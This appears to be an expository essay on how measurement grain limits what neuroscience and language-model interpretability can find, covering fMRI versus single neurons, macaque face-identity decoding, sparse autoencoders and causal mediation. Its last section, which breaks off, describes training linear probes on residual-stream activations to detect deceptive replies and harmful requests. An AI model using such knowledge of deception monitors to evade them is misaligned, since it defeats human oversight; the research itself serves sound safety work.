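# How the granularity of access shapes which mechanisms interpretability can find

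## What brain recordings and model internals can and cannot separate

Neuroscientists who study behaviour and computer scientists who study language models both look for mechanisms, meaning the parts of a system and the causal links between them that turn an input into a behaviour. Granularity, or grain, affects which mechanisms they can find and which they overlook or misdescribe. Grain is the size of the units, in space or time, that a measurement or analysis keeps separate. A brain scan with one number for a million cells has a coarse grain, while an electrode beside a single cell has a fine one.

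Neuroscientists can distinguish only the brain activity that their instruments record separately. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, can record every number a model computes, but must decide which groupings of those numbers to treat as parts. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) shows why this decision matters in practice, using the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something that tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. The first kind of refusal would carry over to new cases much more reliably, but the two look alike in the model's outputs.

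### The scales of brain recording

Neurons signal to one another mostly with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. No instrument records all the spikes in a human brain, and the common methods miss different things.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. It tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but its spatial resolution is poor. Williams and Henson (2018) explain in *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience* that the signal comes from tens of thousands of neurons active at the same time, mostly near the surface of the cortex, and that the tissues between brain and electrode blur it further. Wendel, Väisänen and colleagues (2009) report in *EEG/MEG Source Imaging* that researchers can locate a source to within a few centimetres when they model the head as a set of spheres, and more accurately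 with realistic head models. Adding electrodes helps up to about 128, beyond which noise cancels the benefit.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) has better spatial resolution but much worse temporal resolution. It measures blood oxygen, which rises and falls with local activity, and cannot separate changes less than about a second apart. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* reports that voxels, the smallest units of volume in fMRI, are typically 2 to 4 millimetres per side, and that cortex has about 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A 3-millimetre voxel full of cortex therefore holds about 1.35 million neurons.

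Much smaller voxels are now possible. In *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026) scanned people at 10.5 tesla with voxels of 0.35 millimetres, each holding fewer than about 2,000 neurons. Signals from the eyes arrive mainly in the fourth of the six layers of the primary visual cortex, and at this resolution a peak of activity appeared there in every subject. When one of the subjects was also scanned at the more usual 7 tesla with 0.8-millimetre voxels, the peak did not appear. Because the magnet changed too, voxel size may not fully explain the difference. When the researchers deliberately misplaced the inner boundary of the cortex, the peak seemed to lie in the deep layers, which would suggest feedback from other brain areas instead of input from the eyes. They corrected the error using an anatomical landmark visible only in the finer images.

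Smaller voxels do not remove all of fMRI's limits. Logothetis (2012) argues in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* that the deeper limits lie in the brain's own circuitry. Blood flow follows a region's input and local processing more closely than its output, and experimenters have seen strong blood responses where there was no spiking. The signal may therefore fail to separate excitation from inhibition at any voxel size.

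Researchers need electrodes inside the tissue to record spikes. Single-unit recording isolates the spikes of individual cells next to the electrode's tip. The same electrode also picks up coarser signals. Its high frequencies pool the spiking of cells within 100 to 300 micrometres, and its low frequencies reflect activity around synapses up to 3 millimetres away. The newest silicon probes record many single cells at once. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, placed two 1,536-channel probes in mice and isolated 1,139 neurons per session on average, compared with about 285 when they reduced the data to imitate the standard probe. They also looked for pairs of cells in which one cell's past activity helps predict the other's activity. One large session revealed more such links than four simulated smaller sessions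 with the same total number of channels, because researchers can only detect a link between two cells if they record both at once.

*Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2016) describes electrode recordings as precise in space and time but limited to a tiny subset of neurons. Even a thousand cells are a very small share of the brain. An fMRI voxel, by contrast, pools nearly all the activity in its volume.

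### The units inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Researchers call any number or vector that it computes along the way an activation. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it:

r(l) = r(l−1) + attn(l) + MLP(l)

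Here r(l) is the stream after layer l, attn(l) is the output of the layer's attention block, and MLP(l) is the output of its feedforward block, or multilayer perceptron. The starting vector r(0) represents the token itself, and the model predicts the next token from the final r. In many models the feedforward block takes in the stream after attention has added to it, while in others the two blocks work in parallel. In both designs, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every block's output.

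The attention output is itself a sum over attention heads. A head moves information from some token positions to others, and each head adds its own vector to the stream. The feedforward block breaks down further, into MLP neurons. An MLP neuron has a single activation, which scales a fixed vector, and the block adds up the scaled vectors. (Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" more widely, for any single coordinate of an activation vector.)

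An MLP neuron usually does not stand for a single concept. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents many more concepts than its vectors have coordinates. It gives each concept its own direction, which works because few concepts are active at a time.

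For example, a vector with two coordinates can represent three concepts whose directions point 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two concepts are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, but the average error stays small as long as concepts are rarely active together. Neither coordinate alone stands for any of the three concepts.

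Researchers therefore study directions, which are weighted mixes of many coordinates. To find one, they often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations. The probe's weights are learned from examples rather than taken from the model, so the researcher must already have a concept in mind.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without being told which concepts to seek. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild an activation vector v from a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. In a common form:

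f = ReLU(W_enc v + b_enc)

v̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first line computes the feature activations f, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the vector as a sum of feature directions, the columns of W_dec, each scaled by its activation. Training lowers a loss that penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector (first term) and active features (second term), with λ setting the balance. Designers usually hold the columns of W_dec to a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some error v − v̂ always remains. A transcoder is similar but predicts a block's output from its input, so that its features can stand in for the block's computation.

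A circuit is a subgraph of the model that largely reproduces one behaviour, and its nodes can be components or features of any of these kinds.

### What a coarse measurement loses

Let x be a list of n numbers, the activity of each fine unit, and let y be the list of k measurements. If each measurement is a weighted sum of the fine activity, then

y = Ax

where the matrix A has one row per measurement and one column per unit. Brain imaging already uses this form. *Understanding multivariate brain activity* models a voxel's response as a weighted sum over 180 simulated neurons, and Wendel and colleagues write the scalp signal as d = Lj, with j for the sources inside the head and L for the way their fields reach the sensors. An electrode fits too: its row has a single 1 for the recorded cell and zeros elsewhere. The model is an approximation, since blood flow does not respond to spikes in strict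 proportion, but it captures the main point.

The null space of A is the set of all patterns h for which Ah = 0. Adding such a pattern to the activity changes nothing in the measurement:

A(x + h) = Ax + Ah = Ax

When k measurements are taken of n units and k is less than n, the null space has at least n − k dimensions. For one voxel containing a million neurons, that is at least 999,999 dimensions.

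Collecting more data with the same instrument does not help distinguish x from x + h. Averaging over N repetitions shrinks independent noise in proportion to 1/√N, but the average converges on Ax, which is the same for both. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a different instrument, and so a different A, or an outside assumption about which patterns are plausible. For example, in magnetoencephalography (MEG), the magnetic counterpart of EEG, a current that points straight outward from the centre of a spherically symmetric conductor produces no field outside it. *A minimum assumption approach to MEG sensor array design* points out that no sensor outside the head can reveal such silent currents.

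Apart from noise, two different scalp maps must come from different sources, as Wendel and colleagues note, while two similar maps may or may not. A difference between coarse recordings is therefore good evidence that the underlying activity differs, but finding no difference is weak evidence that it is the same.

Consider a voxel with two intermingled groups of neurons in equal numbers. Group 1 fires 20 spikes per second to picture P and 4 to picture Q. Group 2 does the reverse. The voxel averages them:

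picture P: ½ × 20 + ½ × 4 = 12

picture Q: ½ × 4 + ½ × 20 = 12

Each of the two cells in the voxel responds five times as strongly to one picture as to the other, but the voxel's signal is the same for both pictures. The voxel measures the average of the two cells, A = (½ ½), and the difference between the two response patterns, (16, −16), averages to zero, so it lies in the null space of A.

Perfect balance is unlikely in real tissue. With a mix of 55 to 45, the averages become 12.8 and 11.2. The difference is 1.6, compared with 16 in each cell, but enough repetitions would make it detectable. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen expect that when neurons in the visual cortex respond to opposite orientations, the voxel signal weakens but probably does not vanish. They also describe a worst case with a set of eight stimuli, in which the pairs that differ most in the neurons look most similar in the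 voxels. In the face areas of the monkey brain, fMRI has missed information about identity that single neurons carry.

In the second example, two attention heads in one layer of a model add +3.0 and −2.8 along the same direction, such as one that raises the probability of a particular answer. Their sum is +0.2, the same as if one head had added +0.2 and the other nothing. The two heads push strongly for and against the answer, and an input that disturbs only the second could change the sum by 2.8. A researcher who looks only at the layer's total will miss this and conclude that the layer hardly matters. Heads that oppose each other in this way exist in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

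These examples show two of the ways a measurement can miss a mechanism. Mixing combines parts with different roles into one number, as a voxel does. Cancellation happens when contributions of opposite sign sum to nearly zero, so two strongly active parts look like one inactive part.

Besides mixing signals, a measurement can blur them over time. A neuron that fires five spikes within 50 milliseconds and then falls silent has the same one-second average as one that fires steadily at five per second. Williams and Henson describe MEG work in which networks familiar from fMRI formed and dissolved within 100 to 200 milliseconds, far too fast for fMRI to show. In a language model, the nearest equivalent of time is the sequence of token positions, and averaging over positions can hide a step that happens at only one of them.

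The fourth way, using the wrong units, need not lose any information. If A is square and invertible, its null space contains only zero, and we can recover x exactly from y. But a concept that sat in a single coordinate of x may be spread across every coordinate of y, and someone who inspects those coordinates one by one will find each of them polysemantic.

### Where the comparison between brains and models bends

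SAE features are a learned redescription of a language model's activations, not a finer measurement of them. An SAE computes its features from the activation vector alone, so identical vectors produce identical features, and the features can't contain information that the vector lacks. They usually contain somewhat less, because the reconstruction is imperfect, though they may be far easier to read. Comparing the residual stream to fMRI and SAE features to single neurons is therefore only partly right, since single-neuron recordings can contain information that a voxel discards and that no later analysis of the voxel can recover.

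The residual stream doesn't show which component wrote what. Once two heads' outputs of +3.0 and −2.8 have been added, the vector holds only +0.2, and the two values can't be recovered from that sum. Recording each head before the addition is therefore a finer measurement, because it captures information that the sum lacks. Unlike a neuroscientist with a voxel, an interpretability researcher can always do this, or can recompute the heads' outputs from the previous layer's stream at all positions and the model's weights.

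So "finer" can mean dividing the system into smaller pieces or describing it with a better vocabulary. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction, arguing that levels of abstraction are not the same as spatial or temporal scale. They also complain that researchers often choose a level simply because earlier studies used it.

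More than one set of units may describe the same activity, and some may suit it better than others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Across independently trained SAEs, individual features may appear in some and not others, while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. Hu and colleagues conclude that the choice of unit is a hypothesis that needs testing. Their brain example is the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons.

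### Information that is present and units that cause behaviour

A probe that predicts a property from activations shows that the activations contain information about that property, but not that the model uses it. Williams and Henson give the same warning about decoding from brain scans. Hu and colleagues collect evidence from both fields of this gap between encoding information and using it. Researchers can decode a viewed object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

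To show that a unit matters, researchers change it and watch the output. Mueller and colleagues put this in the language of causal mediation analysis, in which a mediator is anything that lies on the causal path between input and output. They measure its importance by the indirect effect:

IE = m(input | z = z₁) − m(input | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of an answer. The mediator z has the value z₁ when the model runs normally, and "do" means that the researcher sets it to z₂ and lets the rest of the computation run. The test is called ablation when z₂ is zero or an average over many inputs, and patching when z₂ comes from a run on a different input.

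If m is the amount along the answer direction and z₂ is zero, the first head has an indirect effect of 0.2 − (−2.8) = 3.0 and the second has an indirect effect of 0.2 − 3.0 = −2.8. Ablating the whole attention block gives an indirect effect of only 0.2 because the two heads nearly cancel, so even a causal test misses such effects if the unit it tests is too coarse.

Mueller and colleagues describe the trade-offs between testing coarse and fine units. A model has few layers, so even slow methods can test them all, but each layer does many jobs at once, so intervening on one has side effects. Attention heads are also easy to enumerate, but they are almost always polysemantic. MLP neurons are finer still and can be searched exhaustively, though this takes one run of the model per neuron. However, a concept may depend on a set of neurons, and n neurons form 2ⁿ sets. Directions can match concepts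 better than any of these units, but there are infinitely many, and the training used to find one can introduce errors.

A large indirect effect also does not establish what a unit does. When researchers ablate a head, other heads sometimes compensate, which makes the ablated one look less important than it was. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region stops the bird's singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shock that sudden silencing gives to regions downstream. Vilas and colleagues object more broadly that many interpretability studies stop once they have located a component. They cite work on factual recall in which locating the layers that carry a fact was a poor guide to where an edit would change it.

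### A microprocessor recorded in full

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete access would solve the problem, using a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They recorded all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the data.

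"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports what happened when transistors were removed one at a time from a simulated chip running video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the rest were needed by only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game happened to need during start-up and another did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

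Other methods did little better. A few transistors switched at rates that tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as cells in the visual cortex do, but none of those shown directly helped set that brightness. Activity averaged over patches of the chip had rhythms like those of brain tissue, but these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it. An analysis of which patches influenced which others found some real connections, such as the effect of the registers (small stores for intermediate values) on the accumulator, but in one game it missed the accumulator's real effect on the registers. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six components produced some that correctly matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, but these matches didn't explain how the chip processes information.

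The experiment has limits, most of which Jonas and Kording acknowledge. A processor differs from a brain, they deliberately used classic methods naively, and starting up a game exercises many of the chip's functions at once. They suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can often set up such a narrow task by writing prompts that isolate one behaviour. The result therefore counts against the hope that full recordings automatically lead to understanding, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

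Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study also complicates the idea that finer access is better. They had access to the chip at its finest grain, but they were looking for the coarser explanation found in engineering textbooks, which describes registers, adders and instruction decoders and mostly ignores individual transistors. A one-bit adder consists of a handful of logic gates, each made of a few transistors, so a table of lesions sorted by transistor and by game has no row for the adder.

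## Face identity in the monkey brain: present in neurons, missing from fMRI

Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor in their chip but did not find the adder. Neuroscientists who use fMRI usually have the opposite problem, because they can see which regions are active but must infer what the cells inside each voxel are doing. These inferences are hard to check in people, who rarely have electrodes in the region of interest, but easier to check in macaques. A macaque has six small regions in each temporal lobe, called face patches, where most neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. The patches are in similar places across animals, so researchers can scan a patch in one monkey and record neurons from the matching patch in another.

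In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) compared what single-neuron recordings and fMRI reveal about a face's identity (whose face it is) and its viewpoint (the angle it is photographed from). Their monkeys looked at photographs of five men, each from five viewpoints. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) notes in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* that the team recorded neurons in four monkeys and scanned five, but only one monkey underwent both.

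### How pattern decoding works

The "MVPA" in the title stands for multivariate pattern analysis, or pattern decoding. Older fMRI analyses test whether a voxel, or the average of a region, responds more in one condition than in another. Pattern decoding analyzes many voxels jointly and can find signals that are independent of the region's average response (Kragel, Carter and Huettel, 2012). Suppose picture P produces signals of 1.02 and 0.98 in two voxels, while picture Q produces 0.98 and 1.02. The average is 1.00 for both pictures, but the first voxel minus the second is +0.04 for P and −0.04 for Q.

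Dubois's doctoral thesis, *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (2013), describes the procedure for an earlier version of the experiment, with two scanned monkeys and photographs of four men instead of five. Each monkey saw one photograph at a time for 24 seconds, with 24 seconds of grey screen in between. Dubois removed slow drifts from each voxel's signal, put the voxels on a common scale, and averaged the signal from 16 to 26 seconds after the photograph appeared. Each block thus gave one number per voxel, and the numbers from each face patch form a vector y.

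A linear classifier assigns a label from a weighted sum of the voxels:

score = w · y + b

With two labels, a positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. Dubois used a support vector machine, which sets w and b so that the boundary between the labels lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Several two-way classifiers together can handle more labels. The researcher trains on some of the data and measures accuracy on the rest, because a classifier with many voxels and few examples can fit its training data by luck. Guessing would give 20% accuracy for five viewpoints and 25% for four men. Dubois shuffled the labels and repeated the analysis 1,000 times to see how high accuracy could get by chance.

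For the neurons, y held firing rates measured between 50 and 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The classifier was of the same kind, essentially what interpretability researchers call a probe. The electrodes recorded only two or three cells at a time, so Dubois pooled cells from different days and monkeys into one artificial population per patch.

### Viewpoint in both signals, identity in one

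In the 2015 study, Dubois and colleagues could decode viewpoint from fMRI patterns in all the face patches, consistent with the neuron recordings. Neurons in the anterior patches also carried strong information about identity, but the team could not recover it from the scans. The contrast was sharpest in the anterior lateral patch (AL), where neurons carry information about both viewpoint and identity.

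The thesis gives more detail on the individual patches. It covers AL, the anterior medial patch (AM), and two patches in the middle of the temporal lobe (ML and MF), which Dubois combined because their cells behave alike. The table gives the results of this earlier version. For each scanned monkey, the third column gives the rank correlation between the viewpoint classifier's pattern of correct answers and mistakes on fMRI and its pattern on neurons.

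| Face patch | Neurons | Match between fMRI and neurons on viewpoint | Neighbouring neurons share viewpoint tuning | Neighbouring neurons share identity tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML/MF | 68 | 0.71 and 0.73 | strongly | no more than chance |
| AL | 105 | 0.78 and 0.79 | strongly | no more than chance |
| AM | 159 | 0.58 and 0.35 | weakly | weakly |

The fMRI classifier decoded viewpoint better than chance in every patch of both monkeys. AL's neurons tend to respond alike to left and right profiles, which are mirror images, so a classifier trained on those neurons confuses the two. The fMRI classifier made the same mistake, which suggests that it was picking up what the neurons encode and not some unrelated difference between the scans. For AM in the second monkey, the match between the fMRI and neuron classifiers' mistakes was 0.35, which was not statistically significant.

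The 159 neurons in AM were enough to identify the four men almost perfectly, but fMRI patterns from the same patch gave no significant information about identity. Dubois tried larger and smaller patches and several ways of selecting voxels, without success. Dubois also measured how different the responses to each pair of photographs were, once with neurons and once with fMRI, and correlated the two sets of differences. Scrambling the identity labels hardly changed the correlation, while scrambling the viewpoint labels reduced it to chance, so nearly all the agreement between the methods came from viewpoint.

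The fourth man was an exception. His photographs were noticeably brighter than the rest, and classifiers recognized him well from the neurons in ML/MF and AL, and from one monkey's fMRI in the same patches. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy for that fMRI data could have concluded that it carried information about identity, when the classifiers were largely picking up brightness.

Part of the rise in neural identity accuracy towards the front may reflect sample size, since the sample grew from 68 cells in the middle patches to 159 in AM, and decoding usually improves with more cells. However, *Intelligent Information Loss* (Meyers and colleagues, 2015) also found more identity information in the anterior patches. It reports that this information lies in the pattern across neurons, with little in their total activity. That makes it hard to detect with fMRI, because a voxel measures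 something much closer to a total.

### Why scattered neurons disappear

One of three explanations Dubois considered for the failure was that the scanner might have been noisier in the anterior temporal lobe, where identity information is strongest. But the signal-to-noise ratio in one monkey's AM was comparable to that in the other monkey's ML/MF and AL, where viewpoint decoding worked. AL provides clearer evidence against this explanation, because viewpoint could be decoded there and identity could not, even though both analyses used the same voxels and scans, with the same noise.

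Alternatively, identity might depend on too few active cells to affect blood flow. Dubois measured how unevenly responses were spread across each population and found that the identity code was no sparser than the viewpoint code, and slightly less sparse in AL.

The remaining possible explanation was how the neurons were clustered. Dubois compared the tuning of neurons within 1 millimetre of each other, about the width of a voxel. In ML/MF and AL, neighbouring neurons tended to be tuned to the same viewpoints but showed no detectable tendency to be tuned to the same people. Neuroskeptic compares fMRI to a person with poor eyesight, who might miss grains of sand scattered over a surface but see a pile of them.

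A small calculation shows how much clustering could matter. Take two faces, and let dᵢ be the difference between neuron i's responses to them. Suppose these differences average zero across neurons, have standard deviation σ, and have correlation ρ between any two neurons in the voxel. The difference in the average of n neurons then has standard deviation

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

A 1-millimetre voxel holds about 50,000 neurons at the density given earlier. If neighbours are unrelated (ρ = 0), the voxel average typically differs by 0.0045σ between faces. If ρ is 0.1, it differs by 0.32σ, about 70 times more, although the single neurons distinguish the faces equally well in both cases. These values of ρ are illustrative, but they suggest why modest clustering could determine whether a scanner detects the difference.

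The same formula is a reason for caution about "no detectable clustering". Even ρ = 0.001, which is far too small to detect with a few hundred neurons, would make the voxel difference seven times what it would be with no clustering. Identity may therefore be present in the fMRI signal but so weak that finding it would take much more data or finer voxels. Dubois calls identity "very difficult" to pick up rather than impossible.

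Clustering explains the AM results less well than the AL results. Viewpoint and identity tuning were both only weakly clustered in AM, yet fMRI recovered viewpoint and not identity. Something else, such as the size of the viewpoint differences, may have helped fMRI recover viewpoint. The evidence for the clustering explanation is also correlational, because researchers can't rearrange a monkey's neurons and scan it again. It still seems the best explanation available, and it fits a more general argument by Guest and Love. *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* uses proof and simulation to show why fMRI can, in their view, succeed only if the neural code is smooth at the scale of voxels, with similar stimuli producing similar representations. Much of the visual system seems to meet this condition, but identity tuning in AL apparently does not.

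### Human studies that did decode identity

Several groups have distinguished individual faces with human fMRI. Kriegeskorte, Formisano and colleagues (2007) were the first. They found distinct patterns for individual face images in the anterior inferotemporal cortex, near the front of the temporal lobe, but not in the fusiform face area, a face region further back.

Axelrod and Yovel (2015), in *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, found nearly the opposite. They analysed scans of 17 people who had viewed eight photographs of each of two Israeli politicians, Benjamin Netanyahu and Shimon Peres. They tested face regions in the temporal and frontal lobes and the amygdala, using the 20 most face-selective voxels in each, and could tell the two men apart only from activity in the fusiform face area. The scanning protocol was designed to improve the signal from the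 anterior temporal lobe, so neglect of that region can't easily explain why they couldn't tell the men apart there.

These results show that fMRI can sometimes decode who someone is looking at, but they are weaker evidence that Dubois and colleagues were wrong about macaques. Axelrod and Yovel's photographs were nearly all frontal, turned by at most about 10 degrees, while the photographs shown to the monkeys ranged from one full profile to the other. A decoder can tell two frontal faces apart without any representation that stays the same across views. Axelrod and Yovel also chose famous politicians, partly because familiar faces are easier to distinguish. Other human studies have reported identity decoding that carries over to new head angles, including in frontal cortex, so viewpoint does not account for all the positive results.

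It is also hard to know what a successful decoder used. Axelrod and Yovel checked for simple image differences and found average pixel correlations of 0.82 to 0.83 between photographs of the same man and 0.81 between photographs of different men. None of the differences was significant, which makes a crude confound like brightness unlikely. But pixel correlation is a coarse test, and *Patterns of neural response in face regions are predicted by low-level image properties* (Weibert, Flack and colleagues, 2018) found that simple image properties partly predict fMRI patterns in face regions. Two people's faces also differ in many ways at once, and a classifier could use any of these differences to separate them. Different regions may even rely on different ones. *FFA and OFA encode distinct types of face identity information* (Tsantani, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2021) reports that the fusiform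 face area and the occipital face area, a region further back, carry different kinds of information about identity.

The human studies also lacked recordings from neurons in the same voxels, so it is hard to tell whether human face regions cluster identity-tuned cells more than macaque patches do, or whether the decoders relied on properties that merely differ between two people.

### When a decoder succeeds for the wrong reason

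The possibility that a decoder relies on something other than the code it was meant to reveal came up earlier in research on line orientation. Neurons in the primary visual cortex prefer lines at particular angles, and neurons with similar preferences form columns much narrower than a standard voxel. In 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong nevertheless decoded which of eight orientations a person was viewing from voxels 3 millimetres wide. They proposed that each voxel contains slightly more columns of some orientations than of others, and that the classifier combines these small biases. If so, pattern decoding can detect patterns of activity finer than a voxel, as Kragel and colleagues still hoped in 2012.

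Critics found a coarser explanation for the decoding. In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and colleagues reported that orientation preference also varies smoothly across the visual cortex, with each part of the map favouring lines that point towards the centre of gaze. In their data, decoding failed without this large-scale pattern and worked with the pattern alone. Tong's group replied in 2016 that decoding can work without this pattern. In 2018 Zvi Roth, David Heeger and Elisha Merriam traced much of the pattern to the edges of the striped images used as stimuli. The way the stripes meet the border affects the image's contrast, and this effect differs by orientation. When the researchers changed the border, the orientation preferences in the map changed too.

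The decoders predicted orientation correctly, and the visual cortex does contain orientation columns, but it would be a mistake to treat the decoders' accuracy as a measurement of those columns. Hebart and Baker (2017) trace this kind of confusion to the two uses of decoding, prediction and interpretation. For prediction, any signal that works will do, including an edge effect, but interpretation requires a signal that reflects how the brain represents orientation.

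Some methods produce results that look even more like recordings of neurons. In an inverted encoding model, a researcher assumes a set of hypothetical channels, each with a bell-shaped preference for some orientation, and fits the weights W that best predict the voxels y from the channel responses c. Inverting the fitted model then turns new brain data into a bell-shaped curve much like a neuron's tuning. Gardner and Liu (2019) show in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus* that the data do not determine this curve. For any invertible matrix M,

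y = Wc = (WM⁻¹)(Mc)

so the channels c and the remixed channels Mc predict the voxels equally well. The bell shape comes from the researcher's choice of channels, and a researcher who began with two-peaked channels could get two-peaked curves from the same scans.

Even the mirror symmetry found in AL is harder to establish in human studies. According to *Resolving discrepant conclusions regarding the representation of mirror-symmetric face views in human face-selective areas*, the choice of analysis can make human fMRI patterns for left and right views look alike. The similarity appeared when researchers measured Euclidean distance between patterns, or correlated them after subtracting the mean, but vanished when they correlated the original patterns. In macaques, researchers had already found the mirror symmetry in neurons before anyone decoded the scans, but human studies usually lack such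 independent evidence.

Statistical errors can also produce false successes. Hippocampal cells that fire at particular places do not seem to form a neat map, so they should be hard to decode with fMRI, much like identity cells in AL. Several studies nevertheless reported decoding people's positions from fMRI of the hippocampus. *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code* identifies flaws in that work, including test data that leaked into the training data and an assumption that neighbouring voxels vary independently.

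### Which neurons a voxel follows

Recordings from inside a voxel-sized volume suggest that the calculation so far is too simple in treating a voxel as an even average of its neurons. Zaldivar, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity*, implanted fine wires in five macaques, with the tips grouped in a volume of about 1 cubic millimetre inside a face patch. They recorded 157 neurons while scanning the animals at rest in darkness. About half the neurons were in AM, the patch where fMRI had missed identity.

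Of the 157 neurons, 73 had activity that correlated positively with the local fMRI signal (above 0.2), 47 correlated negatively (below −0.2), and 37 had little relation to it. The researchers also sorted the cells by the shape of their spikes. Narrow spikes usually indicate inhibitory interneurons, which dampen the activity of nearby cells, and broad spikes usually indicate excitatory cells, which carry most signals between regions. All 32 narrow-spiking cells correlated positively with the fMRI signal, while the 125 broad-spiking cells split almost evenly between positive and negative correlations.

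If these proportions hold more widely, the fluctuations of the excitatory cells would partly cancel in a voxel's average, while those of the inhibitory cells would add up. A voxel's signal could then mostly reflect a minority of its cells. Zaldivar and colleagues also compared the cells' activity with functional connectivity, the map of which regions fluctuate together at rest. Researchers often read this map as a sign of excitatory communication between regions. One group of 12 narrow-spiking cells matched it best, with a similarity of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

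The other 20 narrow-spiking cells reached only 0.57, below the 0.80 of the broad-spiking cells that followed the local signal. The result therefore rests on 12 cells and favours one type of interneuron, not inhibitory cells in general. Spike shape is also an imperfect guide to cell type. The monkeys were resting in the dark, so the experiment doesn't show which cells would drive the signal while an animal looks at faces. The experiment still adds a reason, besides clustering, why a code in excitatory neurons might barely register in a scan.

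### What a failure to decode can rule out

A failure to decode is evidence against any code that the experiment would probably have detected, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the code is arranged. Neuroskeptic's conclusion from the face study, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is therefore a little too strong.

Suppose a scan detects a clustered code 90% of the time and a scattered code 10% of the time, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no code. If a clustered code and no code are equally likely beforehand, a null result lowers the probability of a clustered code from 50% to about 10%. If the choice is instead between a scattered code and no code, a null result lowers the probability of a scattered code only to about 49%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast between the two cases roughly matches the situation in AL.

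A second experiment in Dubois's thesis produced an even less informative null result. It relied on adaptation, the tendency of neurons to respond less when a stimulus repeats. Adaptation seems well suited to scattered codes because a voxel's signal should fall when one person's face repeats and recover when the person changes, even if the voxel's cells for different people are thoroughly mixed. The experiment found no consistent effect of identity in the two monkeys, but it also found none of viewpoint, although viewpoint information was certainly there. Dubois concluded that the experiment probably lacked the statistical power to detect either.

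In the main experiment, successfully decoding viewpoint showed that the scanner, the images and the classifier all worked, but not that they would have worked for a scattered code. To show that, researchers would need to decode some other property that electrode recordings have shown to be similarly scattered. Until an fMRI experiment passes such a test, its failure to find identity in a region gives little reason to think that the region's neurons do not encode it.

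## Detecting deception and harmful requests with probes on whole activations

fMRI missed face identity in the macaque patches probably because each voxel adds its neurons together with weights that nobody chose. A language model's residual stream is also a coarse unit, but every coordinate of it is available, and a researcher can weight the coordinates in whatever way works best. When the only question is whether a reply is deceptive or a request harmful, this is often enough, and breaking the vector into learned features has so far tended to make detection slightly worse.

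### Training a probe and choosing a threshold

Let r be the residual stream at one layer and one token position. A linear probe scores it with a weighted sum, as the fMRI classifiers did with voxels, and turns the score s into a probability p:

s = w · r + b

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The researcher collects examples with labels y (1 for deceptive, 0 for honest), runs the model on them, and adjusts w and b to lower the average of

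loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The model's own weights stay fixed. A simpler method, one of the baselines in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

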